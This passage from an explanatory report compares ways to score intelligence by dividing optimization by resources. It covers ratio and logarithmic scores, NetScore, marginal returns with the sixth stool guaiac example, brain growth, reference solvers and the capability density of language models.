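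*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison with blind search, using Elo ratings. These ratings, which come from chess, convert the odds of winning into a difference in points, with 400 points for odds of ten to one. Suppose one searcher keeps the best of n independent attempts and another keeps the best of m. If ties don't occur, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best of all, so the odds in favor of the first searcher are n to m and its lead is 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points. Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points, whatever the distribution of scores. Each doubling adds about 120 points, just as it adds one bit in a random search.

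Liu and colleagues then gave four AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) on each of 14 open-ended problems. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. With all the problems combined, every agent was gaining less than that at the largest budgets, so starting again would have helped more than continuing. On one packing puzzle, splitting the 100 million tokens among three sessions raised the score by 264 points compared with a single long session. Independent attempts would need about 4.6 times as many tokens for the same gain.

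The strongest human contestants in the same programming contests kept improving faster than independent sampling would, and overtook the agents within days. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people go on learning about a problem while they work on it.

The experiment's baseline is a fresh attempt by the same agent, which is far better than a random draw. The slope therefore measures how much the agent gains by continuing, not how good its first attempt was.

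In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran frontier models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on difficult mathematics, expert questions and computer terminal tasks, but rose less on some other benchmarks. The researchers caution that a plateau may come from the test's limits on turns or time.

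Some agents stop improving altogether. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that most agents improved at first and then leveled off or got worse, partly because a long history interfered with answers they had previously got right. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models and found that extra tokens clearly improved results on easier benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which was within the noise. The agents had used the tokens to refine their original strategy when the task needed a different one.

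A logarithm is thus a fair summary of how extra compute affects many AI systems over a limited range. It overstates the returns for agents whose performance has leveled off and understates them for people who are still learning.

### Trivial systems under the log quotient

Even if performance were exactly logarithmic, the log quotient would have a serious fault. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the score grows without limit as R falls toward one unit. A system that achieves a single bit with 1.001 units scores about 690. Below one unit the logarithm is negative, so a system that achieves the same bit with half a unit scores −1. The score changes from very large to negative at one unit only because of how we chose to measure resources, since the size of a unit is arbitrary.

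Small systems benefit well before that point. Two random draws score 2.16 on average, more than the second mind's 1.96. The thermostat, with 6.6 bits from 60 comparisons, scores 1.12 and beats the first mind. The log quotient ranks the person above the thermostat, 16 to 1.12, so it removes the thermostat's absurd lead under the ratio score. But if a single comparison brought the room into the band, the thermostat's score would be infinite.

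The obvious repair is to add 1 to R before taking the logarithm, which makes the score O ÷ log₂(1 + R) and keeps the denominator positive whenever the system uses any resources. But when R is much smaller than 1, log₂(1 + R) is almost exactly 1.44 × R, so the score is about 0.69 times the plain ratio and has all the same problems. The idle agent that led by 100 to 1 under Goertzel's formula still leads by 69 to 1.

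Counting in whole operations keeps R from being so small. A single random guess then scores 1.44, and the second mind still scores 1.96. But trillions of operations would be an equally reasonable unit, since the two minds work on that scale. The minds would then score 40 and 50, and the single guess, which uses a trillionth of a unit, would score a trillion.

Researchers use log(1 + R) successfully for a different purpose. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system of AI research agents and predicts its performance from the number of subagents, N, and the running time, t. The prediction depends on the product log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1), which starts at zero, rises roughly in proportion to time at first and then grows more slowly. The constants γ and β, which in effect set the units of time and of subagents, came from fitting the curve to runs of up to 72 hours with one, two, four and eight subagents.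 Someone scoring thermostats, people and AI systems on one scale has no such curve to fit and has to choose the unit some other way.

### Seconds and microseconds

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking even when R is large. Suppose one system achieves 20 bits in 2¹⁰ seconds, or about 17 minutes, and another achieves 30 bits in 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. Their log quotients are 20/10 = 2 and 30/20 = 1.5, so the first system ranks higher. In a unit 2²⁰ times smaller, about a microsecond, the same running times are 2³⁰ and 2⁴⁰. The quotients become 20/30 = 0.67 and 30/40 = 0.75, so the second system ranks higher.

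| Unit of time | 20 bits in 17 minutes | 30 bits in 12 days | Higher log quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.00 | 1.50 | First system |
| 2⁻¹⁰ seconds (about a millisecond) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| 2⁻²⁰ seconds (about a microsecond) | 0.67 | 0.75 | Second system |

The plain ratio doesn't have this problem. Switching from seconds to microseconds divides every ratio score by a million, which leaves the order unchanged, but with a logarithm it adds about 20 to every denominator. The choice of unit acts like the fixed overhead c in O/(R + c). With a very fine unit, the added constant dominates and the ranking approaches a ranking by O alone. With a unit of 17 minutes, the first system has used exactly one unit, so the logarithm is zero and the score is infinite.

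### Subtracting instead of dividing

The log difference avoids both problems. At one unit of resources it equals O, which is finite. Changing the unit subtracts the same constant from every system's score, so the ranking stays the same. The 17-minute system and the 12-day system both score 10 with seconds as the unit and −10 with the finer one. They tie in any unit because the second system took 2¹⁰ times as long to hit a target 2¹⁰ times smaller.

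The zero point does depend on the unit, however. A score of 10 means "ten bits better than blind search" only if the unit is the amount of resources one random draw uses. With that unit, R is at least 1 for any system that tries at least one candidate, so no system can get an unlimited score by using almost no resources.

The base of the logarithm also matters in the log difference. Replacing log₂ with log₁₀ in the log quotient multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. In the log difference, it would make each doubling of resources subtract about 0.3 bits instead of 1, and a system could raise its score by brute force. Base 2 is right because O is measured in bits and blind search gains one bit from each doubling. The formula has no equally natural version for rewards or test scores.

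The log difference also removes much of the incentive to stop early. Recall the program whose ratio score fell as it kept working:

| Operations | O (bits) | O/R | Log quotient | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 2.41 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 2.78 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 14 | 0.35 | 2.63 | 8.7 |

The log quotient is highest at 20 operations, but the log difference is still rising at 40. The log difference rises whenever doubling the resources adds more than one bit. If another 40 operations added only half a bit, the log difference would drop to 8.2, and the program would score highest at 40 operations.

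E, which achieved 10 bits with 10 operations, and F, which achieved 30 bits with 100, also swap ranks. F now scores 23.4 to E's 6.7, with no overhead or threshold to choose. But the log difference has its own failures. For example, it gives a score of nearly ten million to the program that prints ten million identical bits.

### NetScore

A logarithm in a formula doesn't always do anything to the ranking. Wong (2018), in *NetScore*, proposed a measure for neural networks that have to run on phones and other small devices. An earlier measure, information density, divides a network's accuracy by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. NetScore also counts the multiply-and-add operations needed to process one image:

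NetScore = 20 × log₁₀ (a² ÷ √(p × m))

Here a is the percentage of images the network classifies correctly, p is its number of parameters in millions, and m is its number of operations in billions.

Taking the logarithm of the whole fraction can't change any ranking, because a larger fraction has a larger logarithm. Wong included the logarithm for convenience, since the raw values cover an unwieldy range, and borrowed the decibel scale from signal processing. Yudkowsky's two minds have the same O/R, so they still tie after the logarithm is taken. The log difference is also the logarithm of a fraction, but it gives the two minds different scores because the fraction's numerator is 2^O instead of O.

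Squaring accuracy does affect the ranking, but not enough to exclude trivial networks. Wong squared it because a network with very low accuracy is useless however small and fast it is. The test images fall into 1,000 categories, so a network that always gives the same answer is right about 0.1% of the time. If it has one parameter and performs one operation per image, its NetScore is 110. A hypothetical small network with a respectable 70% accuracy, 4 million parameters and half a billion operations per image scores 71.

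None of this shows up in Wong's published comparison of 60 networks, because all of them were serious image classifiers. SqueezeNext, CondenseNet and MobileNetv2 ranked highest. The SqueezeNet family, which does very well on accuracy per parameter, ranked much lower because its networks need more computation.

Cubing the accuracy instead of squaring it would put the respectable network ahead of the one-parameter guesser, 108 to 90. But a guesser doesn't need any parameters, and as its size and computation approach zero, its score rises without limit, whatever fixed power of accuracy is in the numerator.

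## Marginal returns in place of averages

*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes a comment in which the economist Robin Hanson proposed replacing the ratio score with a production function, which gives a system's output for each combination of inputs. The function's partial derivatives show how fast output rises when one input grows and the others stay fixed.

Suppose a program's output is the square root of its computation times its memory. With 100 units of computation and 4 of memory, the output is 20. One more unit of computation would raise it to 20.1, and one more unit of memory would raise it to 22.4. Memory is therefore the better purchase unless a unit of it costs more than about 24 times as much as a unit of computation. The ratio score can't be used to make this comparison because it requires adding computation and memory together first.

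Hanson admitted that production functions are hard to build. Someone has to group many tasks and inputs into a few kinds, then decide which input or feature counts as the system's intelligence. Economists can do this for people, with IQ as one factor among several. Hanson didn't know how to extend the method to arbitrary systems.

Yudkowsky had conceded that his own method was naive, but he asked whether Hanson's was much less so. A partial derivative still divides output by resources, but it uses small changes instead of totals. He also doubted that economists could measure the output of a mind in suitable units. A second ton of steel is worth about as much as the first, but a second copy of a file adds little value, so every worthwhile piece of information is unique. Market prices don't help the designer of an AI system, because the system itself has to decide what things are worth instead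 of leaving that to investors.

He had another objection, specific to intelligence. A production function assumes a set of intermediate tasks, but a clever system often finds a way to skip them. It might even replace money with something else, which would leave an economist without prices to use.

Hanson replied that anyone who struggles to group and measure inputs without a market will struggle at least as much to divide by them. That seems right, because every difficulty Yudkowsky raised about inputs also affects R, and the ratio score also requires combining all the inputs into one number. But Hanson's method produces a whole function rather than the single score Yudkowsky wanted. Hanson later suggested that there may be no useful concept of intelligence broad enough to cover every kind of system.

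Economists' definition of efficiency can't rank two systems that differ in both inputs and outputs. *Is efficiency always the goal?* (Goodwin, Nelson and colleagues, 2014) defines efficiency as getting the highest value of output from given resources, or a given output from the lowest value of inputs, so each half of the definition holds one side fixed. The definition also measures inputs and outputs by their value, which again raises the question of who sets the prices.

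### Marginal return at a system's own size

The simplest way to turn Hanson's idea into a score is to replace the average return with the marginal return. If a system achieves O = log₂(1 + R) bits with R units of resources, the same curve as the radio channel, its marginal return is the slope of that curve, 1.44/(1 + R).

| Resources (R) | O (bits) | Average return (O/R) | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|
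| 0.01 | 0.014 | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.010 | 0.0014 |

From the top row to the bottom, the average falls by a factor of 144 and the marginal return by a factor of nearly 1,000. So scoring each system by the marginal return at its current size favors small systems even more than the ratio score does.

The score also leaves out what a system has already achieved. A program that has found the best possible outcome, worth 20 bits, with 100 operations has a marginal return of zero, because more operations can't improve the outcome. Another program has reached 2 bits with 100 operations and is gaining 0.02 bits from each additional operation. The second program scores higher, although the first reached a better outcome with the same number of operations.

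Marginal return also fails to show which of two well-run systems is better designed. Suppose both add resources until the next unit would yield only 0.001 bits, the least that makes a unit worth adding. One follows the curve in the table, and the other achieves three times as many bits at every size. The first stops at about 1,440 units with 10.5 bits, and the second at about 4,330 units with 36.2 bits. They tie at 0.001 bits per unit because the score reflects only the threshold at which they stopped.

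### The sixth stool test

A famous example from medicine shows how much averages and margins can differ. Neuhauser and Lewicki's 1975 article *What Do We Gain from the Sixth Stool Guaiac?* analyzed a plan to screen people for colon cancer with six tests in a row. Baker (1999), who works through the article in an economics course, explains that guaiac is a tree resin that changes color when mixed with blood. A positive result means there may be blood in the stool, which can be a sign of cancer.

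Neuhauser and Lewicki imagined 10,000 people, about 72 of whom had cancer. They assumed each test would detect eleven twelfths of the cancers that the earlier tests had missed. Their costs included the tests and an X-ray examination for everyone with a positive result.

| Tests per person | Cancers found | Average cost per cancer found | Cost per extra cancer found by the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
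| 1 | 65.95 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2 | 71.44 | $1,507 | $5,500 |
| 3 | 71.90 | $1,811 | $49,000 |
| 4 | 71.94 | $2,059 | $470,000 |
| 5 | 71.94 | $2,268 | $4.7 million |
| 6 | 71.94 | $2,451 | $47 million |

The sixth round of tests costs about $13,000 and finds less than a thousandth of a cancer, so its cost per cancer found is nearly 20,000 times the average. Someone who looked only at averages could easily approve it, because the average cost per cancer found only roughly doubles between the first test and the sixth.

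The marginal figure is the right one for deciding whether to buy the sixth test, but a poor measure of the whole program. Six tests find practically every cancer in the model, while one test misses six of them. Yet scoring each program by the return on its last test would put the six-test program's score about 40,000 times lower than the one-test program's.

Brown and Burrows disputed the $47 million in a 1990 critique subtitled "$47 million that never was". The weakest part of the calculation is probably the assumption that one test finds eleven cancers in twelve. This fits the early optimism about the method. According to *Screening for Colorectal Cancer* (1981), the test's first promoter, Greegor, had found blood in at least one of three specimens from virtually everyone with a tumor. But the whole calculation may rest on only two patients. The number of cancers in the model works out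 at two in every 278 people, and if two patients take six tests each and one of the twelve tests fails, the detection rate is eleven twelfths.

Later modelers have assumed that a widely used version of the test finds only 40% of cancers. If each round in Neuhauser and Lewicki's model found 40% of the cancers still undetected, the sixth would find about 2.2 more, at roughly $6,000 each. The average cost per cancer found would be about $2,600, so the sixth round's cost per cancer would be 2.3 times the average instead of 20,000 times. Neuhauser and Lewicki noted that a less sensitive test lowers the marginal cost.

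Their model also treats the six results as independent. If some tumors hardly ever bleed, the later tests will miss the same cancers as the earlier ones, and the marginal cost will be higher than this new estimate. The average of $2,451 may also have been too low. *Cost of screening for colorectal cancer* (1992) reports that a large community program spent $15,233 for each cancer it found, much more than earlier, less detailed studies had reported. General inflation between 1975 and 1992 would raise the $2,451 only to about $6,400.

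These corrections don't change the lesson about averages, which depends only on diminishing returns. The size of the gap is much less certain, because a marginal return is a small difference between two large totals, and a modest error in the curve can change it by a factor of thousands.

### Comparing systems at the same size

Measuring every system's marginal return at the same R removes small systems' automatic advantage. Take the system in the table and a better one that achieves twice as many bits at every size. At 1,000 units, their marginal returns are 0.0014 and 0.0029, so the better system scores twice as high, as it should. But if the first system has 10 units and the better one has 1,000, measuring each at its own size gives the first a marginal return about 45 times as high.

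A fair comparison requires knowing what each system would do at a size it may never have had. Researchers can test some software by rerunning it with a larger budget, but they can't rerun a person with half a brain, and a thermostat couldn't make use of a trillion comparisons. A single result from each of Yudkowsky's two minds isn't enough to determine how much more either would achieve with additional resources.

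A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggested treating scalability as a separate part of intelligence. On this view, a mind that can use more resources when they become available, and still works with fewer, may be superior to one that does better at a single size but can't grow or shrink. Suppose one system gains 0.1 bits from every unit of resources without limit, while another reaches 20 bits with 100 units and then stops improving. At 100 units, the first has only 10 bits but the higher marginal return. It catches up at 200 units and leads after that.

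Scalability is worth measuring, but the system with 20 bits is better for someone who has 100 units. The marginal return at a common size doesn't reflect this because it covers only the next unit. Adding up the marginal returns from zero to 100 units would correct the mistake. If a system with no resources achieves nothing, that sum equals O at 100 units. The corrected score therefore ranks systems by how much they achieve with the same resources, which is the partial ordering that Yudkowsky had already fallen back on.

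### Charging a price for each unit

Marginal returns can also enter a score indirectly, through a penalty on resources. Subtracting p bits for each unit of resource gives the score O − pR. This is the simple penalty from the idle agent example, with bits in place of rewards. A system with diminishing returns gets its best score by growing until its marginal return falls to p. On the curve O = log₂(1 + R), that happens when R = 1.44/p − 1.

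| Price per unit (p) | Best size | O at that size (bits) | Price-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 13.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 143 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.001 | about 1,440 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,440,000 | 20.5 | 19.0 |

Unlike the ratio score, this score has a best size above zero whenever the penalty per unit of resources is less than 1.44. But that size depends entirely on the penalty. Dividing the penalty by ten makes the best system about ten times larger, and the curve alone gives no reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

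The ratio score also implicitly deducts bits for resources. If the highest ratio in a group is q, deducting q bits per unit of resources leaves the winner at zero and every other system below zero. Among random searches, the winner is a single guess, with 1.44 bits per draw. Ranking random searches by O/R therefore picks the same winner as deducting 1.44 bits per draw, which is so much that a second draw lowers the score, since it adds only 0.72 bits.

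A lower penalty per draw can let brute force win. At 0.001 bits per draw, a random searcher's score keeps rising until about 1,440 draws, when the marginal return of another draw falls to the penalty. By then it averages 11.3 bits and scores 9.9. A cleverer system that finds a 9-bit outcome on its first attempt scores just under 9, so the random searcher wins, even though it needed about 1,440 times as many attempts to get 2.3 more bits.

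The log difference avoids this because the amount it subtracts for an extra unit falls as R grows, matching the decline in the value of another random draw. Subtracting a fixed amount per unit penalizes random search too little when the search is small and too much when it is large.

For real systems, the right penalty per operation can be hard to guess even roughly. The person in the earlier example outranks the thermostat only if the penalty is less than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits per operation. At that penalty, a random searcher that uses one operation per draw would keep raising its score until it had made about five quadrillion draws.

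### What sets the price?

If something is a resource only when it has other uses, as one reader argued, then the price p is the number of bits that a unit of it could have produced elsewhere.

Suppose an owner has 1,000 units of resources to divide between two independent searches. With R units, one search achieves log₂(1 + R) bits and the other achieves three times as many. The owner gets the most bits in total by giving about 250 units to the first and 750 to the second. At that split, one more unit would add 0.0058 bits to either search. If the budget doubles to 2,000 units, this marginal return falls by half, although neither search has changed. The marginal return therefore depends on the owner's situation, and a score that uses it will change when the owner's budget grows.

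In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper argues that an agent whose only end is making money still has reason to use as few resources as possible on it, even when it has more than enough. This conflicts with the reader's argument, which seems to imply that an agent with one final goal gives up nothing by using resources, since no other final goal competes for them. But that goal may require several subsidiary ends, which can compete with one another. A chess program's only goal is to win the game, but time it uses on the fifth move is not available for the thirtieth.

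Piper's point means that the idea of a price still works for agents with a single goal, at least when waste could use up their surplus, but it doesn't help an observer discover the price. The chess program's price for a second of thought depends on how well it would use that second later, so a program that plays endgames badly may put a low price on its time. An observer who accepts that price will penalize the program too little for thinking slowly now. Yudkowsky found the same difficulty in using an AI's internal prices to judge its competence.

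### Brain growth as evidence about marginal returns

Five years after the exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky used marginal reasoning himself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked what the growth of human ancestors' brains shows about the returns on bigger brains. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He thought this alone shows little, because most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms (better ways of using the neurons).

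His argument starts with how the body divides its metabolic energy, which any organ can use. Natural selection favors divisions that increase reproductive success, or fitness. If another unit of energy added more fitness in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favor moving energy to the immune system until the two marginal returns were about equal. So in a species near equilibrium, the last unit of energy used by the brain should add about as much fitness as the last unit used anywhere else.

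Suppose a mutation lets the human brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy, do the same work with 19%. If thinking harder would bring little extra benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should save the energy, just as a person whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting after switching to efficient bulbs. But the brains of human ancestors grew as their algorithms improved. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource when it becomes more efficient to use. Yudkowsky concluded that larger brains must have brought significant extra thinking, and that this thinking must have brought significant extra fitness.

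Savings in one part of a system don't always lead to growth. Yudkowsky imagines meals that each need a bun and a hot dog. A bun always takes one unit of labor, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals take 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. If buns took no labor, the 9 units saved still wouldn't be enough to make a tenth hot dog, which takes 10. A brain with one part that scales badly could face the same limit, so the observed growth is evidence that no such bottleneck was preventing growth at the time.

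The price-adjusted score shows how much this inference depends on the kind of improvement. Suppose a new algorithm lets each neuron do the work of two. If benefits follow the logarithmic curve and the fitness lost per unit of energy is 0.001, the best brain size barely changes, from 1,441.7 units to 1,442.2. If benefits grow with the square root of brain size, the best size doubles. The logarithmic curve is close to the dividing line. When returns diminish faster than that, this kind of improvement makes the best size smaller, and when they diminish more slowly, it makes the best size larger.

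However, a better algorithm might multiply the benefits of a brain of any size. If it quadrupled those benefits, the best size would also quadruple, even with logarithmic returns. So brain growth doesn't rule out logarithmic returns unless we know something about how the algorithms improved.

The inference also assumes that the fitness lost per unit of energy used did not change. In the same model, if that loss fell to a quarter, the best brain would be about four times as large with no change in algorithms. Richer food or cooking could have had some of this effect. So could a change in the ancestors' way of life that made thinking more valuable, such as living in larger groups with more rivals to outwit.

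Yudkowsky recognized several of the limits. The return on brain size has two stages, from neurons to thinking and from thinking to offspring, and the fossil record can't separate them. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom he uses as an example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. Difficult births might also have kept heads from growing further, even if larger brains would have been very useful. But some people have larger heads than average without harm to their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so he inferred that very recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains.

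He concludes that we can learn "very little quantitatively" from the record about the marginal returns on larger brains when the algorithms stay the same, because hardware and algorithms improved together over five million years. The record does count against the claim that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since modern humans didn't need brains a hundred times larger than those of their early ancestors.

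## Whether one formula can avoid both failures

The table below uses each proposed remedy to score a single random draw, a search of a million draws, Yudkowsky's two minds and the program that prints ten million identical bits. A draw counts as one operation, the minimum threshold is 10 bits, and the price-adjusted score deducts 10⁻¹² bits per operation.

| System | O (bits) | R (operations) | Ratio score | Ratio with threshold | Log quotient | Log difference | Price-adjusted score |
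|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 1.44 | 1 | 1.44 | No score | Undefined | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| A million draws | 20.8 | 10⁶ | 0.000021 | 0.000021 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 20.8 |
| First mind | 40 | 10¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 | 0.14 | 39 |
| Second mind | 80 | 2 × 10¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.96 | 39.1 | 78 |
| Identical-bits program | 9,999,999 | 10⁷ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 430,000 | 9,999,976 | 9,999,999 |

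The ratio score ranks the single guess first. A threshold removes the guess, but then the program ranks first, and the million-draw search still scores about 500,000 times as high as either mind. The price-adjusted score ranks the minds sensibly at this price, but it also gives the million-draw search 19 bits more than a single guess just for drawing more times. If the price were a hundred times higher, the minds would score −60 and −120, below both random searches.

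The log difference does best if we ignore the last row. It puts the second mind far ahead and gives the two random searches nearly the same score. The first mind comes last, which is fair if one operation is enough for one draw. But the log difference also has a problem with duplicates.

### Eight thermostats against a mind

Two copies of a system working on separate problems achieve twice the bits with twice the resources, and it seems wrong to call the pair more or less intelligent than one copy. It also seems wrong to give a blind search credit for the one bit or so it gains by running twice as long on a single problem.

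No score based only on O and R can respect both judgments. The following argument is original to this report. It assumes that the score rises whenever O rises and R stays the same, that it doesn't change when O and R both double, and that it doesn't change when R doubles and O grows by one bit.

By the second premise, a system that achieves 10 bits with 100 operations has the same score as one that achieves 20 bits with 200 operations. By the third, it also has the same score as one that achieves 11 bits with 200 operations. So 20 bits and 11 bits get the same score when both take 200 operations, which contradicts the first premise.

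The second and third premises each lead to a specific formula if they hold for any scale factor k, including fractions. Under the second premise, kO bits from kR operations score the same as O bits from R. Setting k to 1/R turns every system into an equivalent one that achieves O/R bits with a single operation, so the score can depend only on O/R. Under the third premise, O + log₂ k bits from kR operations score the same as O bits from R. Setting k to 1/R now gives an equivalent system that achieves O − log₂ R bits with a single operation, so the score can depend only on the log difference.

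The log difference therefore overrates systems that solve separate problems. A thermostat that achieves 6.6 bits with 60 comparisons has a log difference of 0.74. Eight such thermostats in eight houses together achieve 53.2 bits with 480 comparisons, for a log difference of 44.2, which ranks them above the second mind.

They do so because the formula compares them with a blind searcher who must guess all eight temperatures at once and start again if any is wrong. That would take about 10¹⁶ guesses, while a searcher who could find the right temperature for one house before moving to the next would need about 800. We can't tell from O and R which comparison is fair, because they don't indicate whether the bits came from one problem or eight.

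One solution is to compute the log difference for each problem separately and average the results, which gives the eight thermostats 0.74 again. This requires deciding what counts as a separate problem, which is easy for houses but harder for the parts of an essay or a chess game.

### Division with a different numerator

The log difference still involves dividing by resources, because it is the logarithm of 2ᴼ/R and ranks systems exactly as that quotient does. If a draw takes one operation, the quotient is the speed-up over blind search, which is about 1.1 for the first mind and about 600 billion for the second.

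So Yudkowsky's original formula goes wrong mainly because of the scale of its numerator. With O as the numerator, one more bit justifies 10% more resources for a system at 10 bits, but only 0.1% more at 1,000 bits. With 2ᴼ as the numerator, one more bit always justifies twice the resources, which is also what an extra bit takes in a blind search.

A long random search has nearly constant returns when its output is measured as 2ᴼ, because doubling the draws doubles the output. This is why the log difference removed most of the reward for stopping early.

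### More bits from fewer operations

The last row of the table is a problem for any formula whose score rises with O and falls with R. The identical-bits program achieves more optimization than the second mind and uses fewer operations, so every such formula must rank the program higher. This argument, which is also original, holds whether or not the formula includes a threshold, an overhead, a logarithm or a penalty for resource use, as long as both systems qualify for a score.

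Capping the number of bits that count wouldn't help much. A program that prints only 82 identical bits achieves 81 bits with 82 operations, which still beats the second mind, which achieves 80 bits with two trillion operations.

Dominance is only convincing when both systems face the same kind of problem. The two minds do, but the printing program faces a different kind. Dominance had looked like the one comparison that needed no formula, and Yudkowsky's partial ordering relies on a version of it.

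Binary search has the same advantage over the second mind. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A program can use yes-or-no questions to find which half of the remaining range contains the number. Each answer halves the possibilities, which gains one bit, so the program finds the number after 80 questions. Its ratio score is 1 bit per question, and its log difference is 73.7, compared with 39.1 for the second mind. If the range went up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the program would need 1,000 questions and have a log difference of 990.

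Introductory courses teach students to write this program. It scores so well because it can use the answers, much as graded attempts made the identical bits easy to find. If the only answers were "right" and "wrong", it would need about 6 × 10²³ guesses on average, roughly 10²² times as many, but O would still be 80 bits.

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made a similar point with two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but O gives vastly more credit for pressing the first. The reader also noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Giving tacos a lower default probability in the desert could reflect this difference. But the reader thought that finding the right default probabilities was practically the whole problem, because it requires knowing which outcomes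 are hard to achieve.

### Would a better measure of optimization help?

The inquiry that began with *Towards Measures of Optimisation* led to an impossibility result in August 2023. It concerns measures that use a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is, instead of only ranking the outcomes. The result starts from six conditions:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the measure jump.
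2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing.
4. An action that leaves expected utility (the average, weighted by probability) at its default level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Choosing between two actions at random gives the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of choosing each.

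Some measures meet all six conditions, but the proof shows that each is just expected utility, shifted and rescaled. One example is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. The impossibility comes from a seventh, informal requirement that the measure be "interesting and not weird", which includes providing information that expected utility doesn't.

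Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth conditions. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and an O of 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2, but its average O is 0.79 bits.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth condition instead. His measure is the size, in KL divergence, of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce a result at least as good. A version that also handles harmful actions meets the other five conditions.

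The result covers only the numerator of the ratio score. None of the conditions involves resources or how hard an outcome is to reach. If only the two correct strings have any value, Garrabrant's measure would still assign at least 9,999,999 bits to the identical-bits program, because almost all of the default probability would have to move onto those strings.

One reader questioned whether difficulty was compatible with the conditions. Someone who wants to maximize income might earn more from a menial job than from an armed robbery, so the fifth condition gives the job a higher score, even though getting away with the robbery is surely harder. Someone defended the condition in reply, saying that we may only want to credit useful optimization. That is reasonable, but the formula would then have to account for difficulty in some other way.

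### Reference solvers

One practical measure of difficulty is the amount of resources another solver would need to get the same result. If this reference solver needs T units and the system uses R, the system's score is T/R. The speed-up over blind search is one such score, but the reference can be a stronger solver than blind search.

Suppose the reference is a competent but ordinary program for each task. For the number game, the reference is another binary search, so T is 80 and the binary searcher scores 1. For the identical bits, the reference is a short loop that writes one bit per operation, so T is ten million and the printing program also scores 1. If the best ordinary program would need 10¹⁵ operations to match the second mind, the second mind scores 500, and the trivial programs no longer come first.

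This also resolves the conflict over duplicates. Two copies on separate problems double both T and R, so the score stays the same. Running the reference method for twice as long also doubles both. The earlier argument assumed that only O and R could affect the score, but T affects it too, and T depends on whether there was one problem or several. For the eight thermostats, a blind searcher working house by house needs about 800 draws against their 480 comparisons, which gives a quotient of 1.67, the same as for one thermostat.

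The drawback is that someone has to choose a reference solver and find out what resources it would need. Researchers have done this for language models.

### Capability density

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number the model actually has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

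Xiao and colleagues trained six small reference models from a single family, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They fitted one curve that predicts a model's loss on the test answers from its size and amount of training data. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts test performance from loss, adding larger models because the smallest ones mostly scored no better than chance. Running both curves backward converts a test score into the size of the reference model that would achieve it, assuming that model trains on a trillion tokens.

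To see how density differs from accuracy per parameter, suppose a reference model with a billion parameters scores 40% and each tenfold increase in size adds 10 points.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score | Equivalent reference size (billions) | Density | Score per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, ordinary | 0.01 | 20% | 0.01 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Small, well trained | 1 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 50 |
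| Large, ordinary | 100 | 60% | 100 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Large, well trained | 100 | 70% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.7 |

The plain ratio ranks the tiny model first by a wide margin. Density ranks both well-trained models above both ordinary ones, regardless of size, and building a bigger version of the reference model does not raise the score. But density measures how well a model is trained, not how capable it is, so the two well-trained models tie even though one answers far more questions correctly.

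Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while two much newer models, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, reached about 3. Llama-3.1-405B, one of the strongest open models at the time, was not the densest. Of the compressed models they examined, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the larger model it came from.

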